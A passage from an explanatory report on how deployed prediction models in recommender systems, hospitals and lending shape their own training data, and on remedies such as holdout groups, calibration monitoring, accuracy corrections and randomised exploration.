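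Very small probabilities cause trouble well before they reach zero. Here is how uncertain the weighted click rate of clip B would be after 1,000 visits if its true rate is 20%:

| Probability of showing B | Expected showings | Weight of each click | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 14 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 45 percentage points |

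The estimate is correct on average in every row, but in the last row it is 0% about four times out of five, when nobody clicks on B, and at least 100% otherwise. Large catalogues make this worse. If a service reserves 1% of its showings for random picks from 10,000 items, an item it would otherwise never show has a one-in-a-million chance of filling any given showing. Operators can cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the bias.

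### Withholding the score from some patients

A hospital usually learns what happened to all its patients, but the risk score may have changed what happened. The most direct remedy is a holdout group. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the hospital withhold the score for randomly chosen patients, that doctors treat them as they would without it, and that the next model train only on them. The researchers stress that patients who had a score but no treatment are no substitute. Doctors may have left those patients untreated because their risk was low.

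Suppose the hospital in the first section's example withholds alarms for a random tenth of its 1,000 patients. About 15 of the 150 highest-risk patients will be in this holdout, and 6 of them will deteriorate, so the holdout records will again show the true risk of 40%. Nurses would have prevented 3 of those 6 cases with alarms. A sample of 15 patients also gives only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the hospital would need many more patients in the holdout.

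How large should the holdout be? Let N be the total number of patients and n the number in the holdout. Let k₁ be the average cost per patient without a score, such as the number of bad outcomes, and k₂(n) the average cost with a score trained on n patients. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

A larger holdout improves the score for everyone else but leaves more people without it. If k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with unlimited training data and a measures how much a small sample hurts, the total is lowest at

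n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

A population 100 times larger needs a holdout only ten times larger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend erring toward a larger holdout, because losses can rise faster when it is too small than when it is too large.

The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method of calculation gave a best holdout size of 10,271 and another gave 13,313, both about 3% of the total. The choice hardly matters, since the expected number of cases was 8,172 with the first and 8,164 with the second. From the paper's figures, we estimate that the smaller holdout would lead to 16 to 32 extra cases among the women in it, while the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 among everyone else. The ranges are wide because the paper gives two values for k₁. The relationship between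 sample size and accuracy also comes from synthetic data.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, in large populations, using a holdout leads to better overall outcomes than either never updating the model or retraining it on data it has influenced. The proof assumes that the true risks keep changing and that a more accurate score always leads to better outcomes. They acknowledge that other methods could do better if the hospital knew more about how doctors had responded to the score.

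A holdout can also fail if doctors learn which patients the score tends to flag and start treating similar patients in the holdout differently. Withholding the score from whole clinics would reduce this risk, but clinics may serve different kinds of patients.

A random holdout also shows whether the score helps patients at all. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate while doctors stop acting on its alerts, so measuring accuracy can't show whether patients benefit.

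### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Instead of withholding scores, a hospital can train a model to predict a patient's risk under a stated treatment, such as "without extra care". The model learns this by comparing treated and untreated patients in existing records, so the comparison has to be fair. Suppose half of the 150 patients in the alarm group look ill to the nurses, who mostly give extra care to those patients:

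| | Patients | Risk without extra care | Untreated patients | Untreated patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 75 | 60% | 15 | 9 |
| Don't look ill | 75 | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| All | 150 | 40% | 75 | 21 |

Only 28% of the untreated patients deteriorate (21 of 75), although the group's true risk without extra care is 40%. If the records say how ill each patient looked, the model can estimate the 60% and 20% risks separately, and they average to the correct 40%. Without that information, more data won't correct the estimate. This method relies on an assumption called conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same recorded facts, treatment doesn't depend on anything else that predicts the outcome.

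Simply adding treatment as another input, as Lenert and colleagues proposed, doesn't avoid this. If extra care halves everyone's risk, 26% of the treated patients in the example deteriorate, and a model with no input for how ill they looked will estimate that the care has almost no effect. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* warns that treatment can even appear to raise the risk, because sicker patients get more of it.

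Positivity matters here too. If the nurses treated every patient who looked ill, no untreated patients would be left to show the 60% risk. Similarly, if staff follow the score exactly, giving extra care to everyone above 30% and nobody below, the records contain no untreated patients above the threshold and no treated ones below it. A model can still estimate outcomes for the missing patients, but only by extrapolating from people who differ from them. Its records therefore become less informative about the patients it flags as doctors follow it more closely.

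### Monitoring without a holdout

Fybish and Susnjak note that holdouts are hard to implement, so some researchers try to monitor models using the data those models have influenced. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) follow only patients who received standard care. These patients aren't typical, since most had low scores. If doctors start to trust the model more, even fewer high-scoring patients go without extra treatment, so the model's average error among patients receiving standard care can change even though the model hasn't.

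Their solution is to compare patients who have the same score. If the model is still calibrated, then among patients with a predicted risk of 30% who receive standard care, 30% should have the outcome, however many others get extra treatment. This works if treatment depends only on the score and other facts the hospital includes in the comparison. It also works if unrecorded factors bias the comparison by a constant amount, because the method looks for changes. As patients arrive, the method adds up evidence that the relationship between scores and outcomes has changed, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In simulations, the researchers set this limit to give a 10% chance of a false alarm.

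In the simulations, doctors had low, medium or high trust in the model. With no constant term in the treatment formula, they would treat a patient with a predicted risk of 80% about 50%, 80% or 99.98% of the time, respectively. At low and medium trust, the new method detected a loss of calibration much more often than the two alternatives. At high trust, it did about as well as a Bayesian method, and detection took longer. Inverse propensity weighting never detected the problem at high trust, even with the exact treatment probabilities. Risk had changed most among high-risk patients, and almost none of them had gone untreated.

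Feng and colleagues also tried the method on 2,434 records from a surgical registry, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring started in December 2019 and set off an alarm in late 2020, after the pandemic began and anti-nausea treatment changed. When they kept retraining the model and monitored it from October 2020, there was no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. That is still close to chance, so a model can avoid an alarm and still be of little use. The researchers replayed old records, and doctors apparently never acted on this model's scores, so the example tests whether the method detects ordinary drift more than whether it detects feedback.

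A hospital also has to decide what to monitor. In a companion study, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared several options for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The model estimates each patient's risk both with and without a follow-up appointment. The study tested three criteria:

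1. the share of positive and negative predictions that are correct, averaged over all patients
2. the same shares within chosen subgroups
3. whether the predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup

The researchers tested each criterion on data where doctors chose who got an appointment and on data where a lottery did. Both favoured the recommended option, but the lottery did so less strongly. In 12 simulated scenarios, patients' risk suddenly increased after the 500th patient.

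A procedure that ignored the effect of the appointments was the fastest to detect a change in everyone's risk, because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped at deployment, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Of the procedures that accounted for the appointments, those using the third criterion were consistently the best at detecting the change.

The lottery sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment but slowed it when the change affected those without one, because doctors had left more patients without an appointment. With the third criterion, lottery data and ordinary records performed about equally well, so Feng and colleagues consider ordinary records a reasonable choice for this model. That conclusion again depends on conditional exchangeability. The procedure is also unlikely to detect a change among patients for whom doctors nearly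 always make the same choice.

### Correcting the accuracy figures

These procedures detect that a model has become less accurate but don't measure its current accuracy. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (June 2026) proposes a way to measure it. Recorded accuracy can be very misleading. In the paper's simulation with the published hospital model mentioned earlier, the apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, even though the model's predictions never changed. An AUC can drop below 0.5 when treatment prevents nearly all the outcomes the model predicts.

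The correction requires an estimate of E, the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model causes. E is negative if the model prevents them. Let D be the recorded outcome and A an alarm. Then

- share of alarms that are correct = P(D | A) − E / P(A)
- share of bad outcomes that the model flags = 1 − P(D | no A) × P(no A) / (P(D) − E)

In the example of 1,000 patients, nurses prevented 30 deteriorations, so E is −0.03. The records show 30 deteriorations after 150 alarms and 40 among the other 850 patients:

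| | In the records | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are correct | 20% | 20% + 0.03/0.15 = 40% |
| Share of deteriorations flagged | 30 of 70 (43%) | 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 60% |

Both corrected figures match the original ones. In practice, nobody observes E directly, so the study multiplies the average effect of treatment by the share of patients treated, once for the period before deployment and once for the period after, and subtracts the first result from the second. Suppose extra care lowers risk by 20 percentage points, and nurses gave it to 5% of patients before deployment and 20% afterwards. Then E = (−0.2 × 0.20) − (−0.2 × 0.05) = −0.03.

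The result is accurate only if the estimated effect of treatment is accurate. If the hospital thought care lowered risk by 10 points instead of 20, it would conclude that 30% of alarms are correct instead of 40%. According to the study, this error nearly disappears when capacity is fixed, for example in a full intensive care unit, because the model can't increase the number of patients treated. But that assumes the hospital misjudges the effect equally before and after deployment. The model changes which patients get the beds, so the two errors could well differ.

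In simulations with a million patients, the recorded share of correct alarms was off by about 65% when the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. However, the simulations were designed so that no factor missing from the model affected both clinicians' decisions and patients' risk, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a hospital.

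The method also assumes that the model affects care only through alarms, so it can't account for neglect of patients with low scores. It handles one prediction per patient or hospital stay, which rules out systems like Toronto's that update the risk every hour. It corrects totals without identifying which patients the alarms saved, so it is more useful for monitoring or recalibration than for training a new model from individual records.

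### Is it acceptable to withhold a useful score?

Holdouts avoid many of these assumptions, but they require withholding the score from some patients, an ethical problem that Chislett and colleagues discuss in detail. Doctors are normally expected to use an accurate score when it could benefit a patient. Trials usually justify random assignment by uncertainty about which treatment is better. That uncertainty is gone once a score has proved useful, and if the score turns out to be useless, the hospital has no reason to keep it.

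They reply that the alternatives can also harm patients. Retraining without a holdout can make the scores worse for everyone, and never retraining lets them go out of date. In their view, a holdout is easiest to defend when a missing score does little immediate harm. Their example is SPARRA, the Scottish admission score, because it predicts admissions a year ahead and GPs also consider many other things.

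The Epic Sepsis Model is at the other extreme, updating its predictions every 15 minutes for patients who may need urgent treatment. Chislett and colleagues call a holdout for this model a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. Their judgment assumes the model helps patients, which isn't obvious given how poorly it did in an outside evaluation. Sepsis models that do work still present a dilemma, because the danger of a wrong score usually rises with the danger of having no score.

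Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Random selection without consent avoids this bias but could damage trust in the health service. Selecting whole clinics would give patients in the same clinic the same care, but care would differ between areas.

Hospitals can also limit how many patients go without a score, and for how long. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues select the holdout shortly before each update, so most patients get scores most of the time. Another option is a staggered roll-out, in which clinics start using the score at different, randomly chosen times. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced a score for emergency admissions this way. Nobody loses a score they already had, and every clinic eventually gets the new score. But once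 the last clinic has started, no comparison group remains for later updates. The estimated effect can also become outdated because the link between a score and the treatment it prompts tends to change over time, according to *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025).

A third option is to randomise alarms only near the threshold. If the alarm normally sounds at 30%, the hospital could toss a coin for patients with scores between 25% and 35%. This is easier to justify because the benefit of an alarm is least certain there. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a related design, regression discontinuity, which needs no coin toss and compares patients just above a threshold with those just below it. Both designs measure an alarm's effect only for patients near the threshold, so they can't show what would happen to an untreated patient with a score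 of 80%.

| Method | Route addressed | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exposure with inverse propensity weighting | Selection | The probability of every recommendation | Small probabilities make estimates unstable, and zero makes them impossible |
| Holdout group | Influence | Outcomes of random patients without scores | Some patients lose a useful score |
| Staggered roll-out | Influence | Random start dates for each clinic | The comparison ends when every clinic has the score |
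| Randomising near the threshold | Influence | Scores, alarms and outcomes near the threshold | Says little about patients at high risk |
| Prediction under a stated treatment | Influence | Treatments and the reasons for them | Unrecorded reasons bias the estimates |
| Monitoring patients under standard care | Influence | Scores, treatments and outcomes | Detection is slow or impossible if nearly all high-risk patients get treated |
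| Correcting accuracy figures | Influence | Treatment rates before and after deployment, and the effect of treatment | Errors in the estimated effect carry over into the result |
| Marking text that a model wrote | Authorship | The origin of every record | Text that people have edited is hard to classify |

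## Which lessons from recommenders hold for clinical models?

Jiang and colleagues advised recommender designers to keep exploring and to keep adding new items. Whether a hospital could use that advice depends on how closely the feedback loops in clinical models resemble those in recommenders.

### What the two fields share

In both fields, the log depends on the model that was in use, but the damage is easier to find in a recommender's log. An engineer can count how often the service showed each clip, so a clip shown only 20 times stands out. A hospital may have a label for every patient, so searching for missing data won't reveal the bad outcomes that treatment prevented.

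Checking a model against its own log can also mislead in both fields. The greedy recommender that stopped showing clip B looked perfectly calibrated. In a hospital, prevented deaths can make a good model look worse, and premature palliative care can make a bad one look better. Good results on older records don't rule out these errors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that AUC can't fall after deployment under certain conditions, but those conditions don't include the model's earlier AUC, so they apply equally to models that ranked patients well or badly.

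If a model is always followed, its data will lack the comparisons needed to correct it, whether the model is a recommender that never shows a clip or a clinical score that a ward always acts on. This limits the adherence check that Balcarcel and colleagues suggest for models that seem to be failing. If staff always follow the model, the hospital can't confirm from its own records that the model is succeeding, because no similar patients went without the recommended care.

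### Differences that change what retraining does

Retraining tends to strengthen a recommender's early preferences, because clicks usually confirm its recommendations. A hospital model's warnings tend to weaken instead, because they prompt treatment that usually prevents the predicted outcome. Both patterns have exceptions. Users may not click on a joke they have already heard, and a patient who doesn't get ECMO because of a poor prognosis may be more likely to die. In a hospital, the effect of retraining depends on whether a high risk score leads to more care or less. Suppose one mortality score prompts extra checks on the general ward and also rules patients out of ECMO. Retraining on all of these patients would lower predicted risk for the ward patients and raise it for the ECMO candidates. The hospital could separate the two effects only if it had logged what staff used each score for.

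Recommenders and clinical models also lack different information. A recommender never observes a user's taste. A hospital observes death with little error, but it never observes what would have happened to the same patient under different care. It also can't repeat a decision to withdraw life support, whereas a platform can show a user the same clip again next week, though the user's taste may have changed by then.

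*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that withdrawing treatment from patients predicted to die prevents learning even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from 50 patients and all 50 die, a retrained model learns the same thing whether none or 20 of them could have survived with treatment.

A recommender makes thousands of minor decisions about each user, while a clinical model contributes to a few serious ones about each patient. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a mild interest became extreme only after hundreds of showings, and hardly any patient will be scored that often. The clinical loop runs from one patient to the next, as the outcomes of earlier patients change the scores of later ones. The nearest equivalent of degeneracy would be a predicted risk that approaches 0 or 100% for a whole type of patient. This can happen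 in one round of retraining, as in the ECMO example, where the predicted survival of transplant patients fell from 9% to 0%.

The number of decisions also determines how soon anyone can detect a loop. The Toronto ward would need about 7,100 alerts, more than seven years' worth, to detect an effect of the size researchers expected there. On the Chinese video platform where users see about 400 videos a day, 18 users produce about 7,100 showings in a day. Showings to the same person aren't independent, so a proper test would need more users, which a large platform has.

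Hospitals also update their models far less often. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, report that the developers of QRISK, the British heart disease score, update it every year. The second version of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, came about 13 years after the first. Cursor's code suggestion model has an update cycle of two hours at most, so it could go through more than 4,000 updates a year. If a loop needs 66 updates to settle, Cursor's would settle in less than six days. A hospital that retrains once a year will probably see its patients and treatments change long before the loop settles, so it should worry more about the first one or two retrainings than about where the loop would end up.

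Jenkins and colleagues want clinical models to adapt much faster. They propose a system that continually tests a model on new patients and uses the results to adjust it. They recognise that a model can change its own data, and suggest continual testing as a possible solution that needs more research. But if a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, such a test counts the warning as an error. Unless the test accounts for treatment, the system would adjust the model to stop giving these successful warnings, and would do so sooner than yearly updates would.

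Finally, a clinician can overrule the model. A viewer can't react to a clip that never appears, but a doctor can treat a patient whose case the model classes as hopeless, and the result then enters the records. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large data sets may make it possible to identify such cases. These cases would preserve some of the comparisons that are lost when doctors strictly follow the model. However, the treated patients may have looked stronger to their doctors than their records suggest, and a model trained on them would then be too optimistic about other patients with similar records.

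### Accuracy, exploration and new items in a hospital

Jiang and colleagues found that a perfectly accurate greedy recommender makes interests drift quickly. In a hospital, greater accuracy reduces one kind of label damage and increases another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a bad outcome, and two models each raise 150 alarms:

| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
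| Correct alarms | 60 | 90 |
| False alarms | 90 | 60 |
| Labels changed if staff prevent half of the correctly predicted outcomes | 30 | 45 |
| Labels changed if staff withdraw treatment and every false alarm comes true | 90 | 60 |

The more accurate model amplifies errors less but helps staff prevent more outcomes. Even a model that raised 100 alarms, all of them correct, would change 50 labels if staff prevented half of the outcomes. The more accurate model is still better for patients, but more of the labels used to train its successor will have been changed by prevention.

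Accuracy also wouldn't have helped the transplant patients in the ECMO example. If 9% was their true chance of survival with ECMO, then 9 of every 100 would have lived with it, but under the rule all 9 are recorded as deaths, even though the model's estimate was correct.

Exploration is much harder to justify in a hospital than in a recommender. On Facebook Watch, users gained most when other people did the exploring. In medicine, too, the benefit goes mostly to others, since patients who take on the risk of an experiment may never need the improved model. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) notes that exploration can be unfair to the individuals involved, but that a system can also be unfair if it explores too little to learn.

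Exploration fits most naturally where doctors don't know which option is better, as with two reasonable treatments or a score near the alarm threshold. This is narrower than the exploration Jiang and colleagues had in mind, in which a random recommender shows every item equally often, including those the user seems to dislike. A hospital that explores only in borderline cases won't learn about patients whom everyone wrongly considers hopeless.

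Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a randomised trial of a prognostic model can take several years, and that changes in patients and practice may have made the model outdated by then.

The advice about growing the pool of items has no clear counterpart in medicine, because diseases don't get replaced. New patients arrive every day, but a model predicts from their features, so another patient with sepsis adds to an existing type, just as another football clip adds to the football category. New treatments make old records outdated but don't reduce the model's influence on new ones. A hospital can come closest by limiting how often the model influences each type of patient, as a holdout group does.

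### Loans that nobody made

Lenders have the same missing-data problem as recommenders, but each decision matters a great deal to the applicant. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub issued loans for 53,367 of them, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. It rejected the other 337,277, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The default rate among issued loans is 16%, but the rate among all applicants could be anything from 2% to 89%.

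Even the features aren't fully comparable. The records show the amount rejected applicants asked for, but for borrowers they show the amount of the loan, which LendingClub's credit department may have reduced.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) presents rare evidence about the missing outcomes. Monedo, a company that offered small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad (at least three months of missed payments), compared with 39% of loans approved in the usual way. The experiment produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of usual approvals would have.

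The other data in the study can't reflect Monedo's usual mix of applicants. They include 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, so even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall bad rate would be only 58%. But Kozodoi and colleagues say that Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applications. At those rates, and if the random sample is typical, 73–84% of rejected applicants would have failed to repay, and the other 16–27% would have been good customers.

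Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the loans it had approved. When tested on past borrowers, the model seemed to select applicants of whom only 1.4% would default. Among new applicants, 21% of those it selected defaulted, a gap the lender could not have seen in its own log.

Over 500 rounds, the simulated model improved as data accumulated, but the share of bad loans among its selections was still 6 percentage points higher, on average, than for a model that had learned from everyone's outcomes. Error amplification in hospitals is more destructive because it adds false labels, whereas the loan simulation's labels are correct but many are missing.

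Like the greedy recommender, a lender that retrains corrects its overestimates of people but not its underestimates. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that exploits this difference. It temporarily adds each new applicant to the training data as someone who repaid, retrains, and approves the loan if the resulting model predicts repayment. The imaginary repayment changes little if the bank already has many defaults from similar people, but if the bank has almost no data, it can lead to an approval, and the bank then sees whether the applicant repays. The optimistic starting estimates for clips work the same way, but a bank loses far more on a default than a platform loses on a clip that nobody clicks.

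Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that a lender's model can become badly wrong even if people's behaviour doesn't change. In their example, there are two types of applicant and everyone would repay, but the model has a single parameter, so it can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. If it were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best it could do would be to give both types a 50% chance of repaying. But if the lender lends only to the type the model favours, which makes up 10% of applicants, it sees only repayments, and retraining pushes the parameter to its limit. The model then gives the other 90% the lowest chance of repaying that it can express. A more flexible model could represent the fact that everyone would repay, but it would still have no data about the people the lender refuses.

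Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assuming a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and training against the worst case within it. For a standard logistic model, one round of this differs from retraining on everyone's outcomes by at most

(R/γ) × share of applicants refused × average width of the range,

where R limits the size of the features and γ is the curvature of the loss, as before. In their lending simulation, the method came close to the results of retraining with all the labels. But a bank that knows nothing about the people it refuses has to use a range from 0 to 1, and the guarantee is then weak. They point out that hospitals have the same gap when a label comes from a diagnostic test, because patients who never take the test have no label.

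### Guessing the missing outcomes

Some lenders fill in the missing repayment outcomes with predictions, a practice called reject inference. On the Spanish data, when a model ignored refused applicants, 24% of the loans it would have approved went bad. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter raised this to 31%. Kozodoi and colleagues' method reduced it to 22%. It uses a simple model to label some of the refused applicants, leaving out those who differ most from past borrowers, and then trains a stronger model on the enlarged data. In their simulation, this recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing outcomes.

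Kozodoi and colleagues got more from using guessed labels to test a model. They gave refused applicants random labels, with probabilities based on earlier scores, and averaged the model's results over many such draws. This reduced the typical error in the model's estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. They conclude that lenders have more to gain from better testing than from reject inference.

A hospital can't copy this directly. A lender knows exactly which outcomes are missing, whereas a hospital would first have to work out which of its recorded outcomes the model had changed.

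### Exploration with a right to refuse

The three design factors transfer to lending about as well as they do to hospitals. A more accurate model still yields no outcomes for people the bank refuses. New applicants keep arriving, but the bank learns nothing from the types of people it never lends to. Charging risky applicants more instead of refusing them would produce outcomes, but the higher rate can itself cause defaults, as Pagan and colleagues note. This would replace a selection problem with an influence problem, which is closer to the hospital's.

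That leaves exploration, in which a lender approves some applicants below its usual threshold. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting both how far below the threshold a lender goes and how often. It argues that without exploration, biased data can lead lenders to set thresholds too high and exclude too many people from minority groups.

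*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a South African lender that offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Loan officers divided the applications they had rejected into hopeless and marginal ones, and a computer then randomly chose which of the marginal ones they should approve. The sample contained 787 applicants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*.

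The extra loans appeared to be profitable, though much less profitable than ordinary ones. Six to twelve months later, applicants whom the computer had selected were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry than those it hadn't, but they also reported more stress. So this exploration seems to have benefited many of the people involved. The experiment provides no evidence about applicants whom officers considered hopeless, just as randomising only borderline cases in a hospital provides none about the other cases.

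The officers approved only 53% of the loans that the computer selected for approval, partly because they had a financial incentive to be cautious. The comparison was still valid because Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it hadn't, whatever the officer then decided. A hospital could randomise a model's recommendations in the same way and leave the final decision to the doctor, though overruling makes the effect harder to detect. If doctors follow 53% of the recommendations to treat and treat nobody else, the difference between the groups shrinks by almost half, and the hospital needs about 3.6 times as many patients to detect it.
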